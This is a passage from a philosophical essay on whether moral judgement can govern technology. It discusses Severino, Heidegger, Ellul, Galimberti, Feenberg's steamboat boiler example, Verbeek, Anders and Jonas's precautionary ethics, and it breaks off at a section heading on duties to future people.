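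Colaiori (2022), in *Razionalità della tecnica e irrazionalità della produzione giuridica nel mercato capitalistico dell’informazione*, reconstructs Severino's view of technology as the "supreme form of action", able to dominate every other force, including law. In this view, lawmakers take the content of their rules from technology and do little more than announce what has already happened. Colaiori finds the same outlook in "technological neutrality", a principle that Italy wrote into its electronic communications code in 2003. Under this principle, rules should not impose one technology or discriminate against another. They set out the function a technology must fulfil and allow any technology that fulfils it, so companies can adopt a more advanced one at once. But the example also supports Irti's position, because by Colaiori's own account lawmakers specify what the technology must guarantee,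 and one that does not guarantee it is unacceptable.

Irti agreed with Severino about more than one might expect. In *Diritto e tecnica* (2016), Irti looked back on the debate and described law as a will that commands other wills and is worth as much as its power to enforce itself. He denied that any values above history could tell lawmakers what to choose. This position is called legal nihilism, though Alvazzi del Frate argues in *Nihilisme juridique et responsabilité* (2020) that equating it with cynicism or indifference to values is a mistake. Irti rejected Severino's view that there is one technology with an aim of its own. He saw many techniques, including law, with different purposes that only sometimes converge.

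Irti illustrated the disagreement in a newspaper article quoted by the Fondazione Bassetti. He began with the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled the trial of Admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg. The judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on breaches of the law of submarine warfare, after the American admiral Chester Nimitz stated that the United States had also waged unrestricted submarine war. Speer concluded that a technical development, the use of aircraft and better detection, had annulled a legal norm. Irti saw in this an early version of Severino's view. He replied that law, and the politics behind it, is a different power that can contest the others' dominion over the world, and that history is therefore a struggle whose outcome nobody can foresee.

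Speer's conclusion was too strong. The Nuremberg judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules, but declined to punish him for it because of what the British and Americans had done. They still considered the norm valid, though it had failed to restrain either side.

Severino could have used his argument about means and ends against Irti. Governments need computers, laboratories and police equipment to enforce their laws, and they must keep this equipment more advanced than what lawbreakers have. Irti himself wrote that the apparatus of coercion is technical, and that the skill of legislation lies in fitting means to ends. But officials can depend on a tool without making its growth their purpose. For example, an inspector who uses a laboratory to detect a banned chemical uses one technology to limit another.

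Other jurists have gone further than Irti. Colaiori reports that Luigi Mengoni, who joined the debate in 2001, held that politics, and therefore the law that expresses it, had been able to reduce the power of technology. In *Potenza della tecnica, potere del diritto*, Pietropaoli (2023) draws on two 1965 texts by the legal theorists Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt to argue that nobody can regulate human society by technology alone. Technology aims at precision and repeatable results, while law is unavoidably imperfect. If this is right, technology cannot simply replace law, though lawmakers may still choose not to restrain it.

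Irti has the better case on whether the outcome is already fixed. Severino would have to show that the wills behind technology always end up on one side, but the firms, armies, patients and regulators who use it want different things from it. Still, Irti gives no reason to expect restraint. A parliament can order people to build a machine faster as easily as it can forbid the machine, and in his view no standard above its will makes either choice wrong. A ban with no other basis will last about as long as the majority that passed it. Irti himself quotes Nietzsche's prediction that people will bow to a law only for the moment, then try to undermine it with a new majority.

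### Severino's own view of becoming

Severino himself rejected the belief in becoming on which his argument about limits rests. In the lecture he argued that if burning wood becomes ash, then at the end the wood *is* ash, and a thing is something other than itself, which is a contradiction. He concluded that nothing turns into something else or passes into nothing. In his view, the wood, the ash and every moment of the fire are eternal. What people call change is eternal things coming into view and leaving it, much as the sun keeps shining after it has set. He called the belief in becoming "Folly" and saw the civilisation of technology as its climax.

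The usual reply to Severino is that the same matter was wood at noon and is ash at one o'clock, and that nothing is both at once. He anticipated a simpler reply, that ash takes the place of wood, and answered that people mean the wood itself has become ash. He could also say that the matter has become other than it was. But a thing can have different properties at different times and still be the same thing, just as a man who loses his hair is still the same man.

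Severino rejected the belief in becoming, but his argument about limits doesn't depend on that belief being true. He was telling those who hold it what it commits them to, and he could be right about that even if the belief is false. He did not see technology's dominance as final, because he thought the belief in becoming was bound to fade, though not through anything that people did. Ialenti (2023) gives a similar account of how philosophers removed the divine limit and opened the way to technology, and then asks whether becoming, as the "ultimate limit", can itself be overcome.

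He replaced it with the limit that nothing can be other than itself. Nobody can cross that limit, so it gives no engineer a reason to turn down a job. He also held that all willing is violence, even in charity and love, because it tries to make things other than they are. On this view, the official who bans a poison and the manufacturer who sells it make the same mistake, so telling them apart requires a different standard.

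## Does technology follow a logic of its own?

Severino traced the dominance of technology to a belief about what exists and what passes away. Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and the Italian philosopher Umberto Galimberti instead examined how people in a technical society see things, choose methods and divide up work. Each concluded that moral judgement comes too late or can no longer restrain technology. Their critics answer that people already build their values into machines, and can do so deliberately.

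### Heidegger and the river on call

Most people think of technology as a means humans use for their own ends. Heidegger's 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology* calls this view correct but not yet true. The view fits a weather vane as well as a radar station, so it misses what is new about modern technology. It also leads people to think that everything depends on using technology properly, and they try harder to master it the more it seems to slip from their control.

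Heidegger held that technology is first of all a way things appear to people. His best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the banks and left the river as it was, but the plant's engineers see the river as a supplier of water pressure for turbines. He thought even the scenic Rhine had become something the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups. He called such things *standing-reserve*, meaning stock ready for further use. He called the underlying demand to treat everything as stock *Gestell*, translated as "Enframing". This demand extends to people too, as when managers talk of human resources.

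The essay hardly mentions ethics, so readers have to infer its position from a remark about standards. Heidegger warned that people might come to pursue only what they can put in order for use, and take all their standards from that. Suppose officials ask how to use the Rhine responsibly, including how much water to leave for the fish and who should get the electricity. They have already accepted that the river is something to allocate. In this sense, an ethics of use comes too late, because it covers how to divide the stock but not why the river should be stock at all. Heidegger wrote that human activity "can never directly counter this danger". In *The Turning* (1962), he added that technology only seems to be a means in human hands.

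Heidegger was not a determinist. He denied that Enframing was "a fate that compels", and he hoped that reflection and the arts might open another way of seeing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded technology's grip as a symptom of a mistaken attitude to Being that had lasted almost 25 centuries. His claim that rules cannot reach the root of the problem is weaker than a claim that they have no effect.

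Heidegger's contrast between old and new technology is too sharp. He said that a windmill, unlike a power plant, does not unlock energy to store it, but medieval millers dammed streams and held the water in ponds until they needed it. A rule that comes too late by his standard can also still have practical benefits. If the law makes a hydroelectric plant let enough water through for salmon, they can live in the river even if officials still see it as a resource. Heidegger might say that the officials have only added the fish to their list of resources. That objection applies to an official who values salmon only at their market price, but not to one who thinks it would be wrong to wipe them out.

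The deeper difficulty in using Heidegger against ethics is that he was worried about a threat that has already affected what human beings are. He wrote that this threat does not come in the first instance from lethal machines, so a country could ban every dangerous machine and still face it. Ethics could therefore govern technology, in the sense of preventing harm, without answering him.

### Ellul and the one best way

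Ellul, a French legal scholar and lay theologian, wrote about methods more than machines. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean all the methods that people choose for their efficiency, in every field from surgery to advertising. He thought these methods had come to form a system that nobody directs.

Ellul argued that when people compare two methods and one gives measurably better results, they regard the matter as closed. A surgeon who learns of an operation with fewer deaths, for example, does not treat adopting it as a matter of taste. Ellul thought that this now happens everywhere, so that people no longer really choose a method but only recognise which one works best. He called this automatism. He also held that technique grows by itself, because each new method creates problems and opportunities that call for others. Cars need roads, traffic control and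 insurance, and thousands of people who each improve one small part advance the whole system without intending to. He thought nobody could reverse this growth within a given civilisation.

Ellul argued that people who work by technique ask whether a method succeeds and see moral objections as beside the point. He thought morality survives, but that people stop using it to judge technique and instead value it according to whether it helps things run. They then admire the traits that efficient organisations need, such as punctuality and steady output, and a new technical morality develops around those traits.

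Jacques Ellul wrote in a 1983 essay that the ethical problem "can only be considered in relation to this system", not to one technical object or another (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics*, 2018). A committee that reviews technologies case by case may find a single drug or surveillance camera acceptable without ever getting to consider the society that all of them together produce.

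Ellul's language makes him easy to misread. In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner (1977) pointed out that Ellul had human beings "desiring, thinking, deciding, acting" at every step, and that he thought technique could advance only by meeting social needs. But in his view, those needs and decisions had themselves adapted to technique. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust and superficial to describe him as a doomsayer. In the 1983 essay he proposed an ethic of "non-power", in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. This is a normative constraint, and recommending it makes sense only if people can still adopt it. His advice therefore departs from the strong claim, although his description of modern society comes close to it.

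The weak point in Ellul's account of choice is the word "efficient". Efficiency compares what people get with what they put in, and somebody has to decide what counts on each side. The surgeon's choice looks automatic because everyone agrees that deaths count. With a car, the buyer may care about the price, the neighbours about the noise and a pedestrian about the shape of the bonnet, and they can't settle whose concern matters more by measurement. Ellul is more convincing where rivals force everyone to use the same measure of efficiency, but then the rivalry causes what he attributed to technique.

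### Galimberti and the end of acting

In *Man in the Age of Technics*, Galimberti starts with an idea he credits to the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, that humans lack the instincts that guide animals and survive only by technical skill. Technique is therefore part of what humans are. When tools were few, people chose an end and then looked for the means. Now that the available means can serve almost any end, people choose their ends from what they can do. Because they need the technical apparatus to reach any of these ends, keeping it running comes first. Galimberti also finds this reversal of means and ends in Marx's account of money and in Severino.

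Galimberti then separates *acting* from *doing*. Acting means having a purpose and being able to answer for it, whereas doing means only carrying out a task that yields a result. He argues that most people in a large technical organisation only do, and that their results add up to an outcome nobody can trace back to what anyone intended at the start.

Galimberti defines ethics as a form of acting in view of ends, so he concludes that it "celebrates its impotence" in a world of doing. Ethics once determined the ends, and technicians found the means. Now technicians produce new realities, and moralists must take a position on things that will exist regardless. Galimberti asks how anyone could stop people from doing what they are able to do.

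Galimberti rejected two answers. Kant judged an act by its intention, but a good intention does not change the consequences. The sociologist Max Weber, and later Hans Jonas, held people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Galimberti replied that our power to produce effects has far outgrown our ability to foresee them. That leaves each worker responsible only for doing a task correctly. His extreme example is the organisation of the Nazi extermination programme, in which, he wrote, "exterminate" had the same simple meaning as "work".

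The account of scattered responsibility is accurate about many offices and factories, but its conclusion goes further than the evidence. In 1961 a court in Jerusalem convicted Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transports to the camps and said that he had only carried out orders. The judges treated what he did under orders as his own action and held him responsible for it. The conviction came too late for the victims, so it is better evidence that people can still assign responsibility than that doing so restrains anyone.

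Galimberti also tested only the ethics of individuals. Drivers don't intend to fill a city with smog, and none of them can clear it through good will, but a city council can measure the smog and restrict exhausts. People acting together may be able to recognize an outcome that nobody intended and change it by a rule. He dismissed this route by saying that politics has sunk to passive adaptation, yet he offered no case in which a government had tried to direct a technology and failed. His point about foresight is stronger, because he observed that some experiments now take place in the world at large and have effects that nobody can undo. His argument holds for those experiments, but as the conditional claim, which applies when people can neither foresee the effects nor reverse them.

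### Winner and the goals that fit the tools

Winner, an American political scientist, described a form of this worry that people can look for in particular cases. He called it *reverse adaptation* and defined it as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". People who already have a tool gradually come to want what it can deliver, rather than starting with a goal and finding a tool for it, as is usually assumed.

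One of Winner's examples is the computer-scored school examination, which changed what people meant by education. Such a test can record only what a student can show by pencilling in squares for four hours. At first, schools wanted to know how well their students were educated. Then students and teachers learned what the test rewarded, and many final-year students in the United States spent most of their time practising that. He quoted an official of the testing organisation, who said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the test did not require it.

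The later history of the test supports both sides. People noticed the distortion and acted on it when the College Board, which runs the test, added a compulsory essay in 2005. But Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, soon found that length predicted very well how sample essays scored and that factual errors did not lower the scores. The Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most candidates in 2021. The essay was meant to restore the test's original goal, but it needed the same kind of mass scoring and fell well short.

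Winner found it hard to see how people could avoid such changes in the long run, but he did not say they had to happen. He thought the relation between driver and car had become problematic, though he rejected the picture of a car with nobody at the wheel. This is a more specific threat to ethics than anything in Heidegger. If people quietly replace a moral standard with the part of it that their instruments can measure, the standard can lose its effect without anyone arguing against it.

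### Habermas on the belief in powerlessness

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that such descriptions blurred two kinds of activity. In *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968) he distinguished work from interaction. Work follows technical rules, which rest on facts about cause and effect. A builder who mixes concrete badly gets a weak wall, whatever anyone thinks of him. Interaction follows norms, which rest on shared expectations that people can justify to one another. A builder who overcharges a trusting customer has done wrong even if the wall is sound. Experiments can settle disputes about concrete, but people have to exchange reasons to settle what builders and customers owe each other.

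Habermas argued that governments had come to treat practical questions about how people should live together as technical ones. Their main task was now to keep the economy stable and growing, which looks like a job for experts. If technical progress dictates policy, the public has nothing to debate except which managers to hire. He called the belief that technical progress dictates policy an ideology, because it protects an existing arrangement by hiding that people could decide otherwise. His remedy was public discussion, open to all and free from domination, about which purposes technical progress should serve.

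The distinction shows that technical knowledge cannot answer a moral question. Engineers can calculate how high a flood wall must be to protect a town, but not whether the town may send the water onto the farms downstream. But this concerns the validity of norms, and Heidegger, Ellul and Galimberti were mostly writing about their effect. The charge of ideology is closer to their concern, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because a belief can be both convenient and true. Prison guards benefit when inmates believe that escape is impossible, and the inmates may still be right. Habermas gave a good reason to distrust people, especially officials, who say that nothing can be done, but it will take examples to show whether something can be.

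Viafora (2018), in *Can Ethics Govern Technology?*, asked whether anyone can still believe that ethics can govern technology, as his own field of bioethics presupposes. He answered the sceptics who follow Heidegger with Habermas's argument that the powerlessness of ethics is not a "natural necessity". He also drew on the Belgian philosopher Jean Ladrière for the conditions under which technology could become an element of moral creativity.

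Ladrière argued in the 1970s that science and technology upset inherited norms but also enlarge human responsibility, because people must now decide matters that were once left to nature. Before hospitals had ventilators, for example, a patient who stopped breathing died. Afterwards, doctors and families had to judge when to switch the machine off, and they worked out new rules about consent and a new definition of death. Nobody could have written those rules before the ventilator existed. One can answer Heidegger's complaint that ethics comes too late by saying that it often comes late and still governs what people do next. But this also fits Galimberti's description of moralists taking a position on a reality that technicians have already made. Ladrière's argument is persuasive about directing a technology after it arrives, but it gives little help to someone who wants to keep one out.

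### Feenberg and the steamboat boiler

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg thought that Habermas had conceded too much. If values enter only through public debate about goals, engineers can treat the design itself as neutral. Feenberg argued that values shape the design too, because technical principles alone rarely determine it. Several versions would usually work well enough, and the choice among them depends on who has a say and what they care about. That choice fixes what the machine is supposed to achieve, so it makes sense to ask which version is most efficient only after the choice is made. He called the result a *technical code*, a social demand that engineers have translated into specifications. Once the code is in place, people forget the demand and see the design as nothing more than good engineering.

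Feenberg's example in *Subversive Rationalization* (1992) was the American steamboat boiler. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the first deadly boiler explosion came on 9 June 1816, aboard the *Washington* on its trial run near Marietta, Ohio. Feenberg's account begins that year, when accidents led Philadelphia to ask experts how to make boilers safer. The Franklin Institute, a scientific society there, later studied boilers for the federal government and recommended rules. Boiler makers and boat owners resisted, and Congress hesitated to interfere with private property.

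In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Only 117 people survived, and Invention & Technology credits the disaster with forcing Congress to act. According to *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, a post on a seafarers' forum, the law passed that year relied on punishing negligent captains and operators and proved ineffective. A second law in 1852 dealt with the boilers and the people who ran them. It reformed the corps of engineers, introduced new safety devices and procedures, and created a federal inspection service, as Bernhardt (2008) describes in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*. According to Feenberg, steamboat accidents killed about 5,000 people between 1816 and 1852.

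He concluded that efficiency had not decided what a proper boiler was. Travellers kept buying tickets in growing numbers, and owners took this to mean that the boats were safe enough and that better boilers would cost too much. Voters and politicians disagreed. Thicker walls and safety valves were possible throughout, and if they had been the obvious technical choice, no law would have been needed to impose them.

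A statistical study, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, supports part of this and corrects the rest. Using new figures for explosions, deaths and traffic, it finds that the law of 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first, while the law of 1838 had no such effect. But it also finds that boilers had been getting steadily safer from the beginning, relative to the distance people travelled. Deaths can rise even as the risk per mile falls. If traffic triples and that risk halves, deaths go up by half. The study suggests that federal research on boilers, and the spread of its results, may have saved more lives than the regulations did.

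Owners had their own reason to want safer boilers, since an explosion could destroy the boat, so some of the improvement would have come without the moral demand. But the drop after 1852 is hard to explain by market forces alone. The government research is harder to classify because it did not limit anyone, but Congress would have had little reason to pay for it if nobody had thought the deaths intolerable.

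The steamboat law did not end boiler explosions either. The *Sultana* blew up in 1865, and *The True Harnessing of Steam*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), calls it the worst maritime disaster in the nation's history. The article also reports 159 boiler explosions in 1880 alone, the year engineers founded the society. By then boilers were also used in factories and other buildings, which a steamboat law did not cover. According to the trade magazine Design World, ASME published a code for testing boilers in 1884. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and after a public outcry the state enacted boiler rules in 1908. ASME published the first edition of its Boiler Code in 1914. The magazine adds that some in industry objected to any regulation as government overreach. The Boiler Code is now what Feenberg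 meant by a technical code, since an engineer who follows it today is unlikely to think of it as a moral rule.

Ellul could have accepted this history and drawn the opposite conclusion. Engineers built safety into boilers because they could express it as the thickness of a plate and the pressure at which a valve opens. On his view, technique had absorbed only the part of morality that could be specified in a drawing, rather than submitting to morality. This view has some merit. A complaint that life on the river had become too hurried would not have produced a standard, and Winner's examination shows what happens to goals that instruments measure badly. But the passengers who would otherwise have died had good reason not to care which interpretation was right, because the norm against killing people for cheaper transport had changed what manufacturers built.

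### Verbeek and designing for values

Galimberti also argued that technology is never neutral, because people who live with it acquire habits that change them. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek accepts this premise but rejects Galimberti's pessimism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Verbeek in a line of thought that began with the American philosopher Don Ihde, who described technology as a mediator between people and their world. Verbeek added a moral dimension to this idea.

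Peter-Paul Verbeek's main example in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan lets parents see the foetus as a separate individual, and also as a possible patient whose defects doctors can detect. Once the scan is available, even declining it is a decision. Parents who learn of a serious condition from it may then have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. They still make that choice themselves, but they would not have faced it in this form without the scan.

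In Verbeek's view, people have never lived apart from technology, so it is a mistake to picture ethics as guarding a border between them. He understands freedom as a relation that people work out with the things that influence them, not as the absence of influence. Parents can learn how a scan is likely to affect them before they agree to it. Designers can ask in advance what their product will lead people to notice and do, and change it if they don't like those effects.

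This may not escape the circle, because if technology shapes people's moral judgement, the judgement they bring to the next technology is partly a product of the last one. Verbeek's reply depends on this influence being partial, and ordinary experience supports him. People who grew up with cars campaign to keep them out of city centres. But his reply is weakest when a technology has given everyone the same habit, because nobody may be left who finds it strange. Ellul would have said that this is the normal condition in a technical society.

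*Value sensitive design* gives designers a method for doing what Verbeek recommends. The American researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed it since the 1990s, mainly for computer systems. Designers first work out which values are at stake and for whom, including people who never use the product. A hospital's record system, for instance, affects patients even though only the staff type into it. Designers then study how these people understand and use the technology, and which technical features help or hinder the values. They move between these tasks as the design changes.

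Friedman and her colleagues applied the method to cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors. They took informed consent as the value and broke it down into parts, such as whether people are told what is happening, understand it and can refuse. They found that web browsers did badly on several of these, then built additions to the Mozilla browser that showed users which cookies were arriving while they browsed. They had turned a moral idea from medicine into a list of features that a programmer could write. But other companies did not have to adopt those features, and most websites went on setting cookies as before.

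The method also leaves open what to do when values conflict. A medical record system that lets any doctor open a file at once may save a life in an emergency, but it also exposes every patient to curious staff. Designers can identify the conflict and sometimes find a way around it, for example by allowing emergency access and logging it. When they can't, they have to judge which value should give way. They also need the authority to act on that judgement, which they may not have, since most designers work for somebody else.

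### When no design is acceptable

Together these replies seriously weaken the strong claim that no moral demand can direct technology in a modern industrial society. Such a society passed the boiler laws against the wishes of a profitable business, and the laws' requirements grew into standards that outlasted the steamboat trade.

These examples are much weaker evidence that people can stop a technology. Under the 1852 law, owners lost some money but kept their steamboats, because engineers could remove most of the danger and leave nearly all of the usefulness. A nerve gas that is less likely to leak from its container still works as a weapon. When the harm lies in the function itself, choosing a different design does not help, because every design that works causes that harm.

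Feenberg starts from the fact that several designs would work, and asks who chooses among them. Deciding to build none of them is different because it takes away the whole benefit, so the people who would have enjoyed it have more reason to resist. Designers also rarely get to make that decision. An engineer who thinks a boiler needs a thicker wall can argue for one and may get it. If she thinks her firm should not make the boiler at all, she can usually do little more than resign, and the firm can hire someone else.

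The boiler rules could also work without full compliance, unlike a ban that a single breach can undo. If one owner in ten had ignored them, the passengers on the other boats would still have been safer. The boiler makers and legislators had 36 years between the first inquiry and an effective law. Thousands of people died in that time, but each explosion was over in a moment, and the survivors could examine the wreck and try again.

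## Can moral judgement reach as far as technological power?

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-born philosopher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, thought that people could neither see nor imagine what the largest technologies do. He called the growing distance between people and their products the *Promethean gap*, after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humankind. In *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, Grelz (2025) explains that this gap separates what people can make from what they can use, and what they can do from what they can feel. If Anders was right, ethics can fail even when no one knowingly breaks a rule, because people do not grasp what they are doing.

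### Anders and the bomb

Anders's main example was the atomic bomb. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), he wrote that people could once imagine more than they could do, and that this had since reversed. He thought a person could at best repent the murder of one man and perhaps imagine ten deaths, but that destroying a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". Distance is part of the reason, since a bomber crew only releases the bomb and does not see its effect, but Anders put more weight on a moral cause. Horror and pity normally hold people back from killing, but they weaken as the deed grows and do not arise when it is too large to picture.

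Anders later exchanged letters with Claude Eatherly, who flew a weather plane ahead of the attack on Hiroshima. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026), Eatherly's tasks that day differed little from those on earlier flights, though the mission killed 70,000 people. Eatherly later attempted suicide several times and spent time in an institution. The journalist William Bradford Huie disputed in 1964 that guilt over Hiroshima had caused the breakdown, so the case is poor evidence about remorse, but better evidence of how ordinary the work could feel at the time.

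Some experimental evidence also supports this. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to cover oil ponds in which migrating birds drowned. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The payments were hypothetical and the deaths were of birds rather than people, but concern barely rose when the number of deaths rose a hundredfold.

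This does not show that moral judgement fails in the same way. Anyone in the study could have said that 200,000 deaths are worse than 2,000. A health minister can choose the vaccine that saves more lives even if both figures leave her equally unmoved. Numbers and procedures let people act on differences they cannot feel, if somebody cares enough to follow them. If Hume was right that reason alone moves nobody, that caring matters a great deal, and Anders had found a real weakness in people's motives, though institutions can partly make up for it.

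Anders did not think the gap was permanent. He told his readers to stretch their moral imagination until it could grasp what they were doing, and to have the courage to be afraid. He rejected the common remark that people were living in an age of fear, because he thought the division of labour had taught them that the bomb was the business of politicians and soldiers, and people don't worry about a problem they aren't allowed to deal with. He answered that nobody is competent to decide about the end of the world, so everyone has the same right to object.

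He also asked people to examine their tools as they would examine their consciences. A high official in the nuclear field who examined his conscience would probably find nothing very wicked there, because the cruelty lies in what the weapon does. Anders therefore adapted Kant's test, which asks whether the maxim, or principle, behind an act could serve as a law for everyone. He argued that people should own only things whose built-in maxims they could adopt as their own, which allows a refrigerator but rules out a hydrogen bomb.

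Anders expected less from abolition than many campaigners did. Even if governments destroyed every nuclear bomb, people would still know how to build one, so they would have to keep deciding not to use it. Severino would have pointed out that this restraint could fail on any day. Anders agreed, and thought people should therefore renew it daily. He did not explain how ordinary readers, however vivid their imagination, would influence the few people with the authority to launch.

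### The assumptions of earlier ethics

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, had known Anders since they were students in the 1920s. Grelz reports that before Jonas published a collection of essays in 1974, he wrote to Anders to apologise that his arguments were so close to Anders's own. Anders replied that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is of his father. But Jonas was more interested in knowledge and public policy than in feeling.

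In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that all earlier ethics had assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people could therefore easily tell what was good for them, and that their actions did not reach far. He thought modern technology had made all three assumptions false.

Jonas illustrated the short reach of action with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, which praises man for ploughing the earth and netting the creatures of the sea. The poem calls the earth "unwearied", and Jonas read its sea as inexhaustible too. People who saw nature this way had no reason to feel responsible for it. They owed duties to their contemporaries, such as neighbours, children and enemies, and nobody blamed them for the unintended later effects of a well-considered act. Modern fleets can exhaust the sea. In 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery because the stock had collapsed.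 Jonas added that the effects of technology accumulate and are often irreversible, so each generation faces a situation its predecessors never did and experience is a poor guide.

The human condition has also become a matter of choice. Jonas discussed research that might slow ageing, drugs and electrodes that might control behaviour, and the genetic alteration of future people. Earlier moralists could advise people on how to face death, but did not need to say how long a life should be.

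This also makes it harder to know what is good. Kant held that an ordinary person needs no science to see what is honest and good, which is plausible for someone deciding whether to repay a loan. But the chemists who developed a non-poisonous, non-flammable refrigerant in 1928 needed scientific knowledge to see its danger. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned only in 1974 that such gases, the chlorofluorocarbons, could destroy the ozone layer. And where engineers can alter human nature, people can no longer simply look to it to find out what is good for them.

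Jonas overstated his case when he spoke of "all previous ethics", because some ancient writers did see that people could damage the land. Deuteronomy forbids an army besieging a city to cut down its fruit trees, and in the *Critias* Plato laments that Attica had lost its forests and much of its soil. But each wrote about a single region, and Jonas was right that no earlier moralist had to ask whether an industrial process might harm the whole planet.

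### Why ignorance calls for restraint

Jonas's central argument is that people's power to act now exceeds their power to foresee and to judge. The refrigerant shows the lack of foresight, because once chemists understood the danger, few people needed persuading that losing the ozone layer would be bad. A treatment that stopped ageing would be harder to judge. Even if economists could predict all its effects, people would still disagree about whether a much older society was a better one. More research can help people foresee effects, but it can't by itself settle that kind of disagreement.

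Jonas argued that people who can affect the distant future have a duty to try to find out how they will affect it. But he held that they cannot fully meet this duty, because their ability to predict lags behind the technical knowledge that gives them their power. Honesty requires them to admit this. By the time they know the effects, the technology may be too entrenched to change, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint, as the second-best thing to wisdom.

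The conclusion needs another premise. Someone who knows nothing about the effects of building a machine also knows nothing about the effects of not building it, so ignorance alone is no reason to prefer either choice. It is a reason for restraint only if acting could cause irreparable loss, while waiting leaves people free to act later. That is often true, but most of the trouble with Jonas's position comes from the exceptions.

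Jonas's new imperative is to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with the lasting existence of "genuine human life". He also puts it more simply: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Kant's test would not yield this rule, because there is no contradiction in wanting comfort now even if humanity ends as a result. Kant also addressed individuals, whereas Jonas was writing mainly for public policymakers.

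He developed the argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. The book adds a method for finding out what is at stake, the *heuristics of fear*. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes its premise: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." Jonas argued that people should imagine in detail what a technology might do to their descendants and discover what they value by noticing what appals them. This fear takes effort, because nobody naturally fears for strangers in the year 2300. Jonas thought that nuclear war was different, because ordinary fear of death would mostly be enough to prevent it. Anders, by contrast, complained that people were unable to fear even the bomb.

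Jonas added the rule that decisions under uncertainty should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He justified it with the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole".

### Deciding about a drug against ageing

Suppose a government has to decide whether to license a drug that doubles the human lifespan. Jonas pointed out in his essay that if people die later, a population of stable size must have proportionally fewer births. The yearly birth rate in such a population is one divided by life expectancy, which is 12.5 births per thousand people at 80 years and 6.25 at 160. If nearly all children survive, the share of people under 18 would fall from about 22% to about 11%. With a lifespan of 800 years, it would be about 2%.

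To apply the heuristics of fear, officials would imagine living in that society, perhaps with closed schools and leaders who hold office for a century. If this disturbs them, they have learned that they value the arrival of new people who see the world for the first time. Jonas thought this might be the hidden benefit of mortality. If some experts then predict flourishing and others stagnation, his rule requires the officials to plan for stagnation. They would refuse a general licence, though they might still allow a small trial that they could stop.

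It is unclear whether the axiom requires them to refuse permanently. The drug would not end humanity, so the axiom would forbid it only if it threatened humanity's "essence". But Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes Jonas as saying that, above all, the possibility of responsibility in the world must survive, and a person of 150 can be as responsible as one of 50. Jonas admitted to a bias against life extension but did not condemn it. He claimed only that no earlier ethics could settle the matter. His method is good at revealing neglected drawbacks, but it does not show how much they should count.

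### The cost of holding back

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to this kind of caution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The strong form of the precautionary principle requires governments to act against a possible serious harm even without proof. Sunstein argued that this forbids every option, because every option carries risks. Refusing the drug against ageing would leave people to die of diseases it might have prevented, and licensing it might harm society. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they fear a new chemical more than a familiar disease, and often trust whatever seems natural.

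Germany's retreat from nuclear power illustrates the problem. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the government closed several reactors at once and scheduled the rest for closure. Power companies replaced much of the lost electricity by burning fossil fuels. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the added air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The estimate depends on a model of what would have happened otherwise, and closing the reactors also removed a small risk of a terrible accident. Even so, caution required weighing the harm from fossil fuels as well as the danger of reactors.

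Jonas has a good reply, because his axiom is much narrower than the principle Sunstein attacked. It forbids gambling with humanity as a whole but allows smaller risks for good reasons. A regulator could therefore weigh the risk of reactor accidents against the harm from air pollution in the usual way. Sunstein himself proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially disastrous risks whose probability nobody can estimate, so their views are closer than their reputations suggest.

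Jonas's rule of putting the bad forecast first fails when both choices might lead to catastrophe. Scientists who study a dangerous virus could let it escape, but without their work the world might have no vaccine when a similar virus spreads naturally. Officials then have to estimate, however roughly, which catastrophe is more likely, and Jonas had hoped to avoid relying on such estimates. They also need some threshold of plausibility, because people can imagine a way for almost any invention to end the world.

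Warnings are also hard to check afterwards. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's argument that it would be unjust to mock prophets of doom when things turn out well, because they speak to prevent what they predict. That is fair to someone whose warning worked, but a false alarm also ends with nothing happening. Telling the two apart requires examining what people did in response and whether it removed the danger.

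### Duties to people who do not exist

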